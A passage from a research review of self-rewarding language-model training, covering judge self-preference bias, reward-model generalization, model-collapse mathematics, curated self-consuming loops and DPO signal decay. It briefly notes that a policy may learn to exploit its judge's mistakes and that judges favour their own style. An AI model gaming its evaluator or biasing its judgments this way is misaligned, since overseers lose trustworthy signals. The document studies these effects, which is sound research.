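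A model that writes faulty code may miss the same fault when it judges, without favouring its own work. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge votes for both equally often, the problem is poor judgement, not self-preference. Poor judgement accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they had measured. Even with this control, Qwen2.5 72B favoured its own wrong answers to mathematics problems by 20 points, though on only 20 problems. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries less often than for other models' inferior ones. That is a reason for caution about Schaffelder and Gatt's results, which also come from news summaries and lack this control.

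Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compared how different judges ranked the same answers. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about the same without a grading rubric, and slightly smaller when the judges could see the name of the model that wrote each answer.

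This design rules out differences in quality as the cause, but it doesn't show which judge is right, because the physicians' review of the answers is incomplete. A model may also write in the way it rates highest, without recognising its own work. Whether it recognises its work matters little for the shift explanation, because a judge can misrank human-written answers just by rewarding features of its own writing that people don't value.

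Chen and colleagues have more direct evidence that style is one of those features. They had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both competitors' answers in a single style, with the content largely unchanged. In one comparison, self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B base version. Length also matters. In Ansari and colleagues' medical questions, an answer twice as long as usual ranked 1.31 places higher, after adjustment for its author.

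Two findings suggest that the effect in a self-rewarding loop may be smaller or even reversed. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges graded answers one at a time, as they do in Meta-Rewarding, than when they compared two answers directly. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave student essays and model-written essays almost the same average mark, 66.2 and 66.4. The AI markers gave the model-written essays lower marks, and their marks were closer to the human marks on the student essays. However, none of these AI markers had been through a self-training loop.

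### What happens when only the answers change?

In a response-shift experiment, researchers keep the prompts and the labeller the same and change who wrote the answers. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran an early one in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, comparing an ordinary ("explicit") reward model with the implicit one that DPO creates. The implicit model scores an answer by its log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$, so every policy trained with DPO can also rank answers.

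The team trained both kinds of reward model, implicit and explicit, on *UltraFeedback*, starting from Gemma 2B. They then tested the models on *UltraFeedback*'s prompts with two new sets of answers from Llama 3 8B, one generated before several rounds of DPO and one after. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs, as it had the old ones. The implicit reward model was less accurate than the explicit one on both sets.

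In a broader test, Lin, Seto and colleagues trained three models on one dataset each and tested them on five others, so that prompts and labellers changed too. The explicit reward model did better than the implicit one in 52% of comparisons on familiar data and in more than 90% on unfamiliar data. For instance, when Mistral 7B was trained on Anthropic HH, its explicit version fell from 72.3% on familiar data to 68.1% on unfamiliar data, while its implicit version fell from 70.7% to 63.2%.

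The difference carried over to iterated training. After two rounds of DPO, the policy had a length-controlled win rate of 13.9% on AlpacaEval when the explicit model chose the pairs, and 11.1% when the implicit model did. Both policies had nearly stopped improving by the second round.

Razin, Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison a year later and looked for the cause. They trained both kinds of reward model on *UltraFeedback*, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish, which changed the wording but should have preserved the meaning and the correct ranking. They also tested the models on mathematics and code.

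| Test | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original *UltraFeedback* answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit model was again less accurate than the explicit model when only the wording changed, but it did better on mathematics and code, so it isn't worse under every kind of shift. The explicit model started out more accurate but lost more from rewording. Its accuracy fell by 8.7 points, which shows that a change in wording can lower a judge's accuracy considerably even when the same answers should still win.

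A smaller experiment shows why the implicit model does poorly. Razin, Lin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained the models to prefer agreement. Both the explicit and implicit models ranked those answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still perfect, but the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time, almost completely reversing the ranking. Training an implicit model on a chosen answer raises the probability of that answer's words, which can lower the score of another answer that says the same thing in different words.

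These results apply only partly to Meta-Rewarding. Its judge writes a grade, and Razin, Lin and colleagues found that a similar judge, which answers yes or no to whether an answer is good, behaves like the explicit model. The experiments also involve no human-written answers. Lin, Seto and colleagues tested a shift from older models' answers to a newer model's, which is the shift that occurs when the policy improves but the reward model stays fixed. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that scores can become unreliable in that situation. The claim about Meta-Rewarding concerns the opposite direction, where a judge trains on new model-written answers and then ranks human-written ones.

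### Does self-training strengthen the taste for a style?

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Differences between human and model writing are well measured, and so is the loss of accuracy when wording changes. Studies of self-preference show that some judges reward their own style, but these studies mostly compare one model's answers with another's. This section infers from figures on overall variety how often two human-written answers differ in style, compared with two answers from one policy. It also infers that training a judge on its own pairs makes it reward its own style more.

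The closest test of that last claim is evidence against it. When Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers, self-preference fell from 0.258 to 0.193 and pro-synthetic bias from 0.558 to 0.368. However, their model only learned to imitate those answers, while a model in a self-rewarding loop learns which of its answers to prefer, and the preferred answers may share a style that the rejected ones lack. Schaffelder and Gatt also trained only once and updated only a small set of added weights, so the result may not hold for several rounds of DPO on the whole model.

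Researchers could settle much of this without new training by testing the judges that Meta-Rewarding produced. They could sort the human-written test pairs by how much the two answers differ in length, layout and likelihood under the policy, then measure each judge's accuracy on each group. If the shift explanation is right, most of the decline after round 2 should come from pairs with large differences, and the judge should increasingly err by preferring the answer that looks more like its own. An equal decline in every group would suggest a general loss of skill.

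## Is this the same thing as model collapse?

Model collapse is a different problem, although one self-training loop can cause both. In model collapse, a model's output becomes progressively less diverse and less accurate as each version trains on text from the version before. The claim about Meta-Rewarding is about how well a judge ranks human-written text. Research on model collapse helps explain why human-like answers might become rare in a judge's training data, but almost none of it measures what then happens to the judge.

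### How copying alone loses variety

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the standard account of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They traced it to three kinds of error: a finite sample can miss rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit.

Sampling error alone can cause model collapse. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are of some rare kind, and that the next model trains on 100 of its answers. The chance that the sample contains none of the rare kind is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model gives those answers a probability of zero, and they never reappear in later models. With a fixed sample size, only one kind of answer eventually remains. The chance that a given kind is the one that remains equals its original share, so the process doesn't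 favour good answers over bad ones.

The same loss appears when a model is a bell curve. Let generation $t$ be a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. Draw $n$ samples from it and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood. The new mean is the sample average $\bar{x}$, and the new variance is the average squared distance from it:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \mu_t)^2 - (\bar{x} - \mu_t)^2$$

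On average, the first term on the right equals $\sigma_t^2$. The second equals $\sigma_t^2/n$, because that is the variance of an average of $n$ samples. Each refit therefore multiplies the expected variance by $1 - 1/n$, and after $t$ generations

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With $n = 100$, about 37% of the variance remains on average after 100 generations. A few runs that keep much more raise this average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

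Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes this shrinkage on average, but it doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues used that unbiased estimate in their theorem and proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1, because random changes multiply. If one generation halves the variance and the next raises it by half, the two changes average to zero, but only 75% of the variance is left. With the unbiased estimate and 100 samples per generation, a typical run keeps about 36% of the variance after 100 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) likewise finds that biased estimates speed up collapse, and that training sets must then grow faster from one generation to the next to prevent it.

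Sampling error accumulates slowly when samples are large. In the bell-curve model, refitting four times to 5,000 samples, the number of prompts Meta-Rewarding had in a round, would remove less than 0.1% of the variance. Language is far more complicated than a bell curve, and seven answers to a prompt are a small sample of what a model might write. Even so, a change that appears by the third round probably has a cause other than sampling error.

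Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. Fine-tuning it on real Wikipedia text cut its perplexity on held-out text from 115 to 34. They then had it continue passages from the training set, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Without any original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, the increase was minor. The models wrote their continuations with beam search, which favors likely text instead of sampling at random, so rare phrasing would have become rarer even in an unlimited sample.

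### Does it help to keep the old data?

Most early studies of collapse replaced the old data with new model output in every generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with adding each generation's output to all the earlier data, including the original data.

They proved a sharp difference for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. Each round produces $n$ examples, labelled by the latest fitted model plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After $t$ rounds, the expected squared error on real data is

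$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\; t, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

After ten rounds, the error is 10 times as large as after the first round under replacement, and 1.55 times as large under accumulation. Under accumulation it can never grow beyond about 1.64 times its first-round size, because the data from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the training set when they are added, so their contribution to the squared error is scaled by $1/i^2$.

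The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, the inputs are uncorrelated, every round adds the same number of equally noisy examples, and the original data stays in the training set. The last assumption matters most, because if the training set grows just as fast but contains only synthetic data, the error rises without limit, though only logarithmically.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on short children's stories. Replacing the original stories with model-written ones raised the error on held-out stories, while adding model-written stories to the originals kept it level or lowered it. In their image experiments, accumulating data only slowed the decline in performance. The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real data" in the language experiment means the data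 at the start of the loop, not human writing.

Self-rewarding loops look more like replacement, because each round of DPO uses newly made pairs. Unlike in replacement, though, training continues from the latest weights, so what the model learned from earlier data can persist after that data is no longer used.

### Errors that more data cannot average out

Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but the error may still never fall to the level that real data alone would give. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a single round of linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. When there are many more examples than inputs, the error on real data is approximately

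$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p_2^2\, c^2$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples, $p_2$ is the synthetic share, and $c^2$ measures how much the rule that labels the synthetic examples differs from the true one. As the dataset grows, the first term shrinks but the second doesn't, so the error levels off unless the synthetic share goes to zero.

Dohmatob and colleagues emphasise that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough for this kind of collapse, but under the formula the effect at that share is small. With $\sigma^2 = c^2 = 1$, a 1% share adds 0.0001 to the error, while a 50% share adds 0.25. Ordinary sampling error falls to 0.0001 only once there are 10,000 examples for every input.

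Dohmatob and colleagues' result is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' because the two concern different sources of error. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' accumulation proof, synthetic labels are wrong only because earlier models learned from finite samples, and larger samples shrink that error. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a fixed mistake in the labelling rule. They also use "collapse" to mean that the error stops falling, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean that the error grows without limit.

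Dohmatob and colleagues' formula comes closest of the collapse results to describing a judge, because it measures how accurately a model predicts labels on real data. For a judge, the input would be a pair of answers and the label would be the preference. If the labels in a self-made dataset consistently favour long answers, collecting more of them won't correct that. But the formula assumes that real and synthetic inputs have the same distribution and only the labelling rule differs. For a judge, this would be a change in the standard, whereas the explanation offered for Meta-Rewarding is a change in the answers. If the synthetic labels were correct, $c$ would be zero and the extra error would disappear.

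Larger experiments suggest that the kind of synthetic text matters as much as the amount. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), models trained for one round on mixtures of natural and synthetic text. Adding rephrased versions of existing text did not degrade performance at foreseeable scales, but adding textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch often did. These results are weak evidence about training over many rounds. According to the theory in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), a language model always collapses when it trains repeatedly on synthetic text alone, and one trained on a mixture stays close to the original distribution only if the synthetic part is limited.

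### What happens when a judge selects the answers

In the results so far, each model is trained on a random sample of its predecessor's output, without selection by preference. In preference training, a judge chooses which answers the next model should imitate, which changes both the direction and the speed of the drift.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a simple version of such a loop. In each round, the model writes $K$ candidates, and a user picks one with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the candidate's reward. This is the Bradley-Terry model extended from two options to $K$. The next model then learns to reproduce the distribution of the winners. As $K$ grows, the update approaches

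$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{p_t(x)\, e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_t}\big[e^{r(y)}\big]}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities sum to one. Each round multiplies by the same factor $e^{r(x)}$, so after $T$ rounds

$$p_T(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{T r(x)}$$

Suppose a model writes three types of answer, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and starting shares of 70%, 25% and 5%. The first round multiplies these shares by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 1.75, gives the new shares.

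| Round | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 38.9% | 21.1% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 13.3% | 35.0% | 51.7% | 1.38 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 19.4% | 77.9% | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 8.4% | 91.2% | 1.91 |

If the first type is the way people typically write, human-like answers almost vanish within four rounds while the average reward rises each round. This isn't a loss if people would also rather read the third type, but if the judge scores it 2 because of its headings and friendly opening, the loop has amplified a bias.

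The gains also shrink after the second round, because fewer low-scoring answers remain to be replaced. Average reward rises by 0.46, 0.57, 0.37 and 0.16 in the four rounds. Ferbach and colleagues proved more generally that the expected value of $e^{r}$ rises by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and that this variance eventually goes to zero. A loop can therefore have diminishing returns even when its judge is perfectly accurate and never changes.

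The drift is slower with fewer candidates. With four candidates per round, as in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, the first type's share would fall to 51% after one round instead of 40%. With $K$ candidates, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of $K$ in one round.

Ferbach and colleagues point out that their recursion has the same solution as the RLHF objective. With many candidates, $T$ rounds of selection give the policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1/T$, measured from the original model. The penalty therefore becomes weaker with every round. The closed form behind DPO leads to a similar result. If each round reached the optimum for a fixed reward and then reset the reference to the latest model, the policy after $T$ rounds would be proportional to

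$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, one such round would have the same effect as ten of the rounds in the table. A round of DPO on a few thousand pairs probably stops well short of that optimum, so this calculation is a better guide to the direction of the shift than to its speed.

The theory assumes that the model can represent any distribution exactly and that the reward function stays the same, but a judge in a self-rewarding loop changes every round. In Meta-Rewarding, for example, the judge's grades became increasingly generous. Ferbach and colleagues also tested their predictions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Each round, they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500, and retrained an image model on those. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate. They also tried rewarding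 the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, which doesn't favour any class by definition. The class proportions still became more and more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Similarly, a judge that gives the model's own style slightly higher marks could drive out human-like answers, even without a rule against them.

### What mixing in real data changes

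Suppose that half of each round's training data comes from the original distribution and half from the selected answers. Ferbach and colleagues' analysis also covers other proportions. If selected answers make up a share $s$ of the data, the update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-s)\,p_0(x) + s\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

where $p_0$ is the original distribution and $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which selection changes an answer's probability. With many candidates, $H_t$ is the exponential factor from before.

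In the three-type example with $s = 0.5$, the original data alone keeps the first type's share at 35% or more, so it can't disappear. The shares settle at about 40%, 19% and 41%. Mixing in real data thus preserves human-typical answers but limits the average reward, which rises from 0.35 to 1.0, half of what selection alone would eventually reach.

Ferbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models behaved similarly. When real images were included in the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Their guarantee about how far the model can drift requires $s < 1/K$, so with four candidates more than 75% of the data must be real, and with seven more than about 86%. The example shows that a mixture can be stable well outside this limit.

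Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, tried to work out how much human data is enough in a loop that accumulates data without selection. They used a measure of distance between distributions that stays meaningful when there are very many possible outputs. Straight-line distance does not, because it can shrink toward zero even between distributions that have no outputs in common. They concluded that the required ratio of human to synthetic data grows faster with the number of possible outputs than earlier work had implied.

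Their theorem gives a ratio that is sufficient, which can be far more than is necessary. Take the three types again, with a rarest share of 5%, perfect training and ordinary sampling from the model. The theorem then asks for more than 800 human examples for every synthetic one. But in that case their own equation for the loop reduces to

$$\dot{\theta} = \mu\,(\theta_0 - \theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's distribution, $\theta_0$ the human one, and $\mu$ the ratio of human to synthetic data. The model moves towards the human distribution for any positive $\mu$, however small. The theorem is more useful when training is imperfect or when sampling favours likely outputs, and it doesn't provide a recipe for how much human data to collect.

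A loop can also keep some variety without real data if more than one reward function governs the selection. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), one reward function selects with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$. If the two functions favour clearly different kinds of answer, the model settles on a mixture in which the first kind's share is close to $q$. For example, if $q = 0.5$ and each function rates the other's favourites about 3 points below its own, the first kind's share ends up between 47% and 53%. Answers that neither function favours still disappear, so human-typical answers survive only if one of the functions favours them.

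Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) had earlier proved a limit on such schemes in *The Alignment Game*. When a model's owner filters the outputs and the public then chooses among the rest, no scheme can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both parties equal influence and make the result independent of the starting model.

### Do traits grow when language models train on their own output?

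The theory suggests that selection amplifies whatever a judge favours. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits grow in language models with and without preference training. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a mystical tone they called "bliss", and trained each new model on the previous one's output. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

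With ordinary fine-tuning, traits usually stayed level or faded. In the experiments where models wrote free-form documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Small changes could stop the growth. In one chat experiment, using 26 seed examples instead of 24 made the trait fade instead of grow. When traits did grow, the text usually became incoherent, and one model with the optimistic trait eventually wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis.

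With DPO, by contrast, the optimistic and mystical traits reliably became stronger when each cycle continued from the latest weights, in some runs until they reached an extreme. They mostly didn't when each cycle restarted from the original model. Self-rewarding loops also continue from the latest weights, so they resemble the condition that amplified the traits.

The resemblance is only partial, because Roe and colleagues had no judge. In their main design, the chosen answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, so every pair directly reinforced the trait. In Meta-Rewarding, both answers come from the same policy, so a style can grow only if the judge prefers answers that show more of it.

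The DPO runs also show that a model can drift without losing variety. As the optimistic trait grew, the model's output at first became less predictable, and its variety fell only in runs where coherence broke down. A policy could similarly drift away from human writing without collapsing, and a measure of diversity alone would not detect the change.

Restarting from the same weights doesn't prevent every kind of decline. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for ten generations, each time fine-tuning the original base model on text from the previous generation. One measure was the correlation between similarity in sentence structure and similarity in meaning. Without filtering, it rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Filtering sustained the correlation when it kept the 70% of passages that a separate,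 larger model scored highest on tasks such as question answering, but not when it was random. The rise and fall resembles the curve for Meta-Rewarding's judge, but the correlation measures the structure of the text and involves no comparison with human preferences.

### When the model checks its own work

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to a self-rewarding loop, because in some of its experiments the model that wrote the training data also filtered it. Four code models each went through five rounds. In each round, the model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. Some filters were fixed external checks, such as whether a program compiles. Others used the model's own scores for its programs.

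The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short programming tasks. For each type of filter, the table gives the version that did best on this benchmark.

| Model | Start | Round 5, no filter | Round 5, external check | Round 5, model's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
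| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model ended far below its starting point, whatever the filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external checks, but the final scores support this only weakly. On HumanEval+, three of the four models scored higher with self-scoring than with the external check. On a second benchmark, MBPP+, two models did best with no filter. The external checks were also limited, since a program can compile and still give wrong answers.

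The selected programs give clearer evidence against self-review. In round 5, 33.4% of Qwen2.5-Coder's unfiltered programs ran successfully, compared with 89.8% of those that passed the compilation check and 32.0% of those the model rated highest. By this measure, selecting programs by the model's scores was no better than choosing at random.

Song and colleagues also proved that if a model gives the same acceptance score to everything it is likely to write, filtering by that score has no effect. In the recursion above, this means $r$ is constant, so the exponential factor cancels and selection stops. Meta-Rewarding's judge came closer to this as its grades clustered near the maximum, although small differences between grades still decided which answers went into the pairs.

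*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on each other's output as well as their own. For an isolated model, selecting more data by human preference always improves long-run alignment with that preference. With two models, selection changes the first model's output, which affects what the second learns, and the first then trains on the second's output. Zhang and colleagues show that this feedback can weaken the benefit of selection or even make selection reduce alignment. They also prove that the pair settles into a stable state if both train on enough real data, under assumptions about the loss functions that large neural networks don't strictly satisfy.

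*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extended the analysis to networks of models, without human selection. Stability depends on how much synthetic data each model uses and on which models supply data to which others, and exchanging data makes the models more alike. Using other models' answers in a self-training loop therefore wouldn't necessarily bring the model's writing closer to human writing, because those other models may be converging on a shared style.

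### What carries over to a judge

Ferbach and colleagues' recursion shows that one of the two problems can occur without the other. Its reward function never changes, so if that function served as a judge, its agreement with people on a fixed set of human-written pairs would stay constant, even as the first type of answer nearly disappeared from the policy's output.

A judge can also get worse without a policy collapsing. The smaller judge that Liang and colleagues trained on its own majority verdicts came to agree less with human voters. The responses came from a fixed dataset, so no policy could have collapsed.

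The part of the theory that applies concerns the judge's training data. In the three-type example, the chance that a random pair of answers contains two of the first type falls from 49% at the start to about 0.07% after three rounds. Among 5,000 pairs, that is a drop from 2,450 to about 4. If a human-written test set consists mainly of pairs like these, the judge by then learns almost nothing about the cases it will be tested on. Selection could cause this within the few rounds that Meta-Rewarding ran, but sampling error alone probably couldn't. The speed depends on the invented rewards, though, and smaller gaps between them would slow the change.

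Scarcity alone doesn't make a judge worse. For the judge's agreement with people to fall, there would have to be some further harm, such as a growing preference for the model's own style, and collapse theory doesn't describe one. Dohmatob and colleagues' formula does suggest why agreement might stop rising, because a consistent bias in self-made labels keeps the error from falling below a certain level. But agreement would then level off rather than fall, and the bias would affect model-written answers as well as human-written ones.

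Studies of collapse also use different measures. They track perplexity, variety, error in predicting a number, or the share of programs that work, none of which measures how often a judge ranks two answers as people would. To connect the two problems, researchers would have to track both in the same loop. In every round, they could sample many answers to the same prompts, measure how common human-typical features remain, and test that round's judge on a fixed set of human-written pairs. If human-typical answers became rare well before the judge's agreement with people fell, that would support distribution shift as the cause. If agreement fell while those answers were still common, the judge's training would be the more likely cause.

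## What else could make the gains shrink?

Gains from self-training can shrink even if the judge never receives a human-written answer. The two answers in a pair may be too similar to provide much training signal, the judge may mislabel them, or the policy may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The loop may also converge as designed, or the model may have nothing left to learn from its own outputs. These causes can overlap, but each predicts something that the human-model shift does not.

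### Pairs that are too alike

DPO learns from the difference between two answers. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss, which gives the direction and size of the training step, is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1 and equals one half when a round begins. The last bracket subtracts the direction that makes the rejected answer more likely from the direction that makes the chosen one more likely, so whatever they share cancels. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the model's internal representations of chosen and rejected answers move closer together during self-rewarding training. The paper's theorem bounds the bracket's size by the distance between these representations, so the gradient vanishes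 as that distance goes to zero.

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how similar self-generated answers are to each other. Using prompts from *UltraFeedback*, they compared the answer pairs in that dataset, which other models wrote, with pairs that Mistral 7B wrote. They scored similarity with a sentence-embedding model, where 1 means identical meaning.

| Who wrote the pair | Similarity of the two answers | Log-probability per token, chosen | Log-probability per token, rejected |
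|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | 0.64 | −1.140 | −1.927 |
| The policy | 0.86 | −0.268 | −0.271 |

If the two gradients in the bracket were equally long and as similar as the texts, the bracket's length would be $\sqrt{2-2s}$ times that of one gradient, where $s$ is the similarity. This factor is 0.85 for the other models' pairs and 0.53 for the policy's own, so the policy's own pairs would give a signal about 38% weaker. But similar meaning is only a rough guide to similar gradients, and the table compares two sources of answers, not successive rounds.

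Training on the more similar pairs also produced the better policy. Mistral's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.8% after training on the other models' answers and 23.7% after training on its own. The same small reward model, PairRM, ranked the answers in both cases. Splitting a fixed amount of self-generated data into more rounds improved results further. The benefit of fresh on-policy answers evidently outweighed the weaker signal per pair.

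The drawback was longer answers, which averaged 2,198 characters after training on Mistral's own text, compared with 1,623 after training on the other models' text, and grew longer still over repeated rounds. Shen and colleagues suspect that forcing the model to separate two very similar and likely answers makes the gradient too large. This could happen in the same loop as the vanishing gradient, though the two seem contradictory. When two answers agree on substance, the little gradient that remains after cancellation may come mostly from features such as length, and training then changes those features.

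To test their diagnosis, they changed the DPO loss. Let $s_\theta = \log[\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)]$, and let $s_{\text{ref}}$ be the same quantity for the reference model. Ordinary DPO uses $\beta(s_\theta - s_{\text{ref}})$ inside $\sigma$, and they used

$$\beta\big(s_\theta-(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \alpha>0$$

The new loss requires a wider margin when the reference model already favours the chosen answer, and a narrower one when it favours the rejected answer. It also includes a term that keeps the chosen answer likely. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2% with answers of 1,977 characters. SPPO, another iterated method with the same prompts and ranker, reached 38.8% with 2,066 characters.

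This supports a link between the loss and length growth but doesn't show that similarity is the cause. Long answers have lower total log-probabilities, so the extra term tends to give more weight to pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter, and acts partly as a length penalty. Meta-Rewarding already controlled length by other means.

A cleaner test would keep the judge fixed and pair the policy's latest answers with answers from an older version. If progress resumed, weak contrast between the paired answers had been limiting it. The human-model shift gives no reason to expect renewed progress, because both sets of answers come from models.

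### Labels on near-equal answers

Similar answers are also harder to label correctly. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, whatever the answers contain. At the start of a round, swapping the labels on a pair reverses its gradient $g$ without changing its size, so the average gradient is

$$(1-\epsilon)\,g+\epsilon\,(-g)=(1-2\epsilon)\,g$$

If a random 30% of labels are wrong, the training signal is 40% as strong as with perfect labels. Random mistakes slow training but don't reverse it unless more than half the labels are wrong.

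In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) argue that self-rewarding loops create such mistakes by making the model choose between answers of similar quality. In their example, a user asks for a weekend craft project. One answer suggests a plant hanger and the other a photo display, and people rate both highly. The model must still mark one as rejected, and its choice changes from one round to the next.

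Their remedy uses those flips to estimate how far to trust the labels. In each round, the latest model and its predecessor both rank the same five answers to a prompt. The consistency $C$ is the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Five answers form ten pairs, so agreement on eight of them gives 0.8. The training loss then mixes both orders:

$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

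At $C=0.8$, training widens the margin only until the model's preference probability reaches 80%, while ordinary DPO keeps widening it. This is a form of label smoothing, which keeps a model from assigning extreme probabilities to labels that may be wrong.

The team tried this on Llama 3, after fine-tuning it on about 3,400 Open Assistant examples. The model ranked responses by its implicit reward, the log-ratio from DPO, because models of this size did worse when they wrote out grades. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of reasoning, science and mathematics questions with known answers.

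| Method | After fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| With the consistency penalty | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

Ordinary self-rewarding gained less than a point, then lost more than twelve points. The penalty prevented nearly all of that loss. Since the tests have known answers, a judge's difficulty with human writing can't have caused the loss.

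Some of the consistency penalty's benefit came from limiting how much the model's preferences changed. A simpler penalty on large changes brought round 2 accuracy to 81.8%, about two-fifths of the way from the ordinary loop's accuracy to the consistency penalty's. Better labels didn't guarantee steady gains. When a separate reward model ranked the answers with help from the tasks' true solutions, accuracy reached 83.1% in round 1 and then fell to 82.1%.

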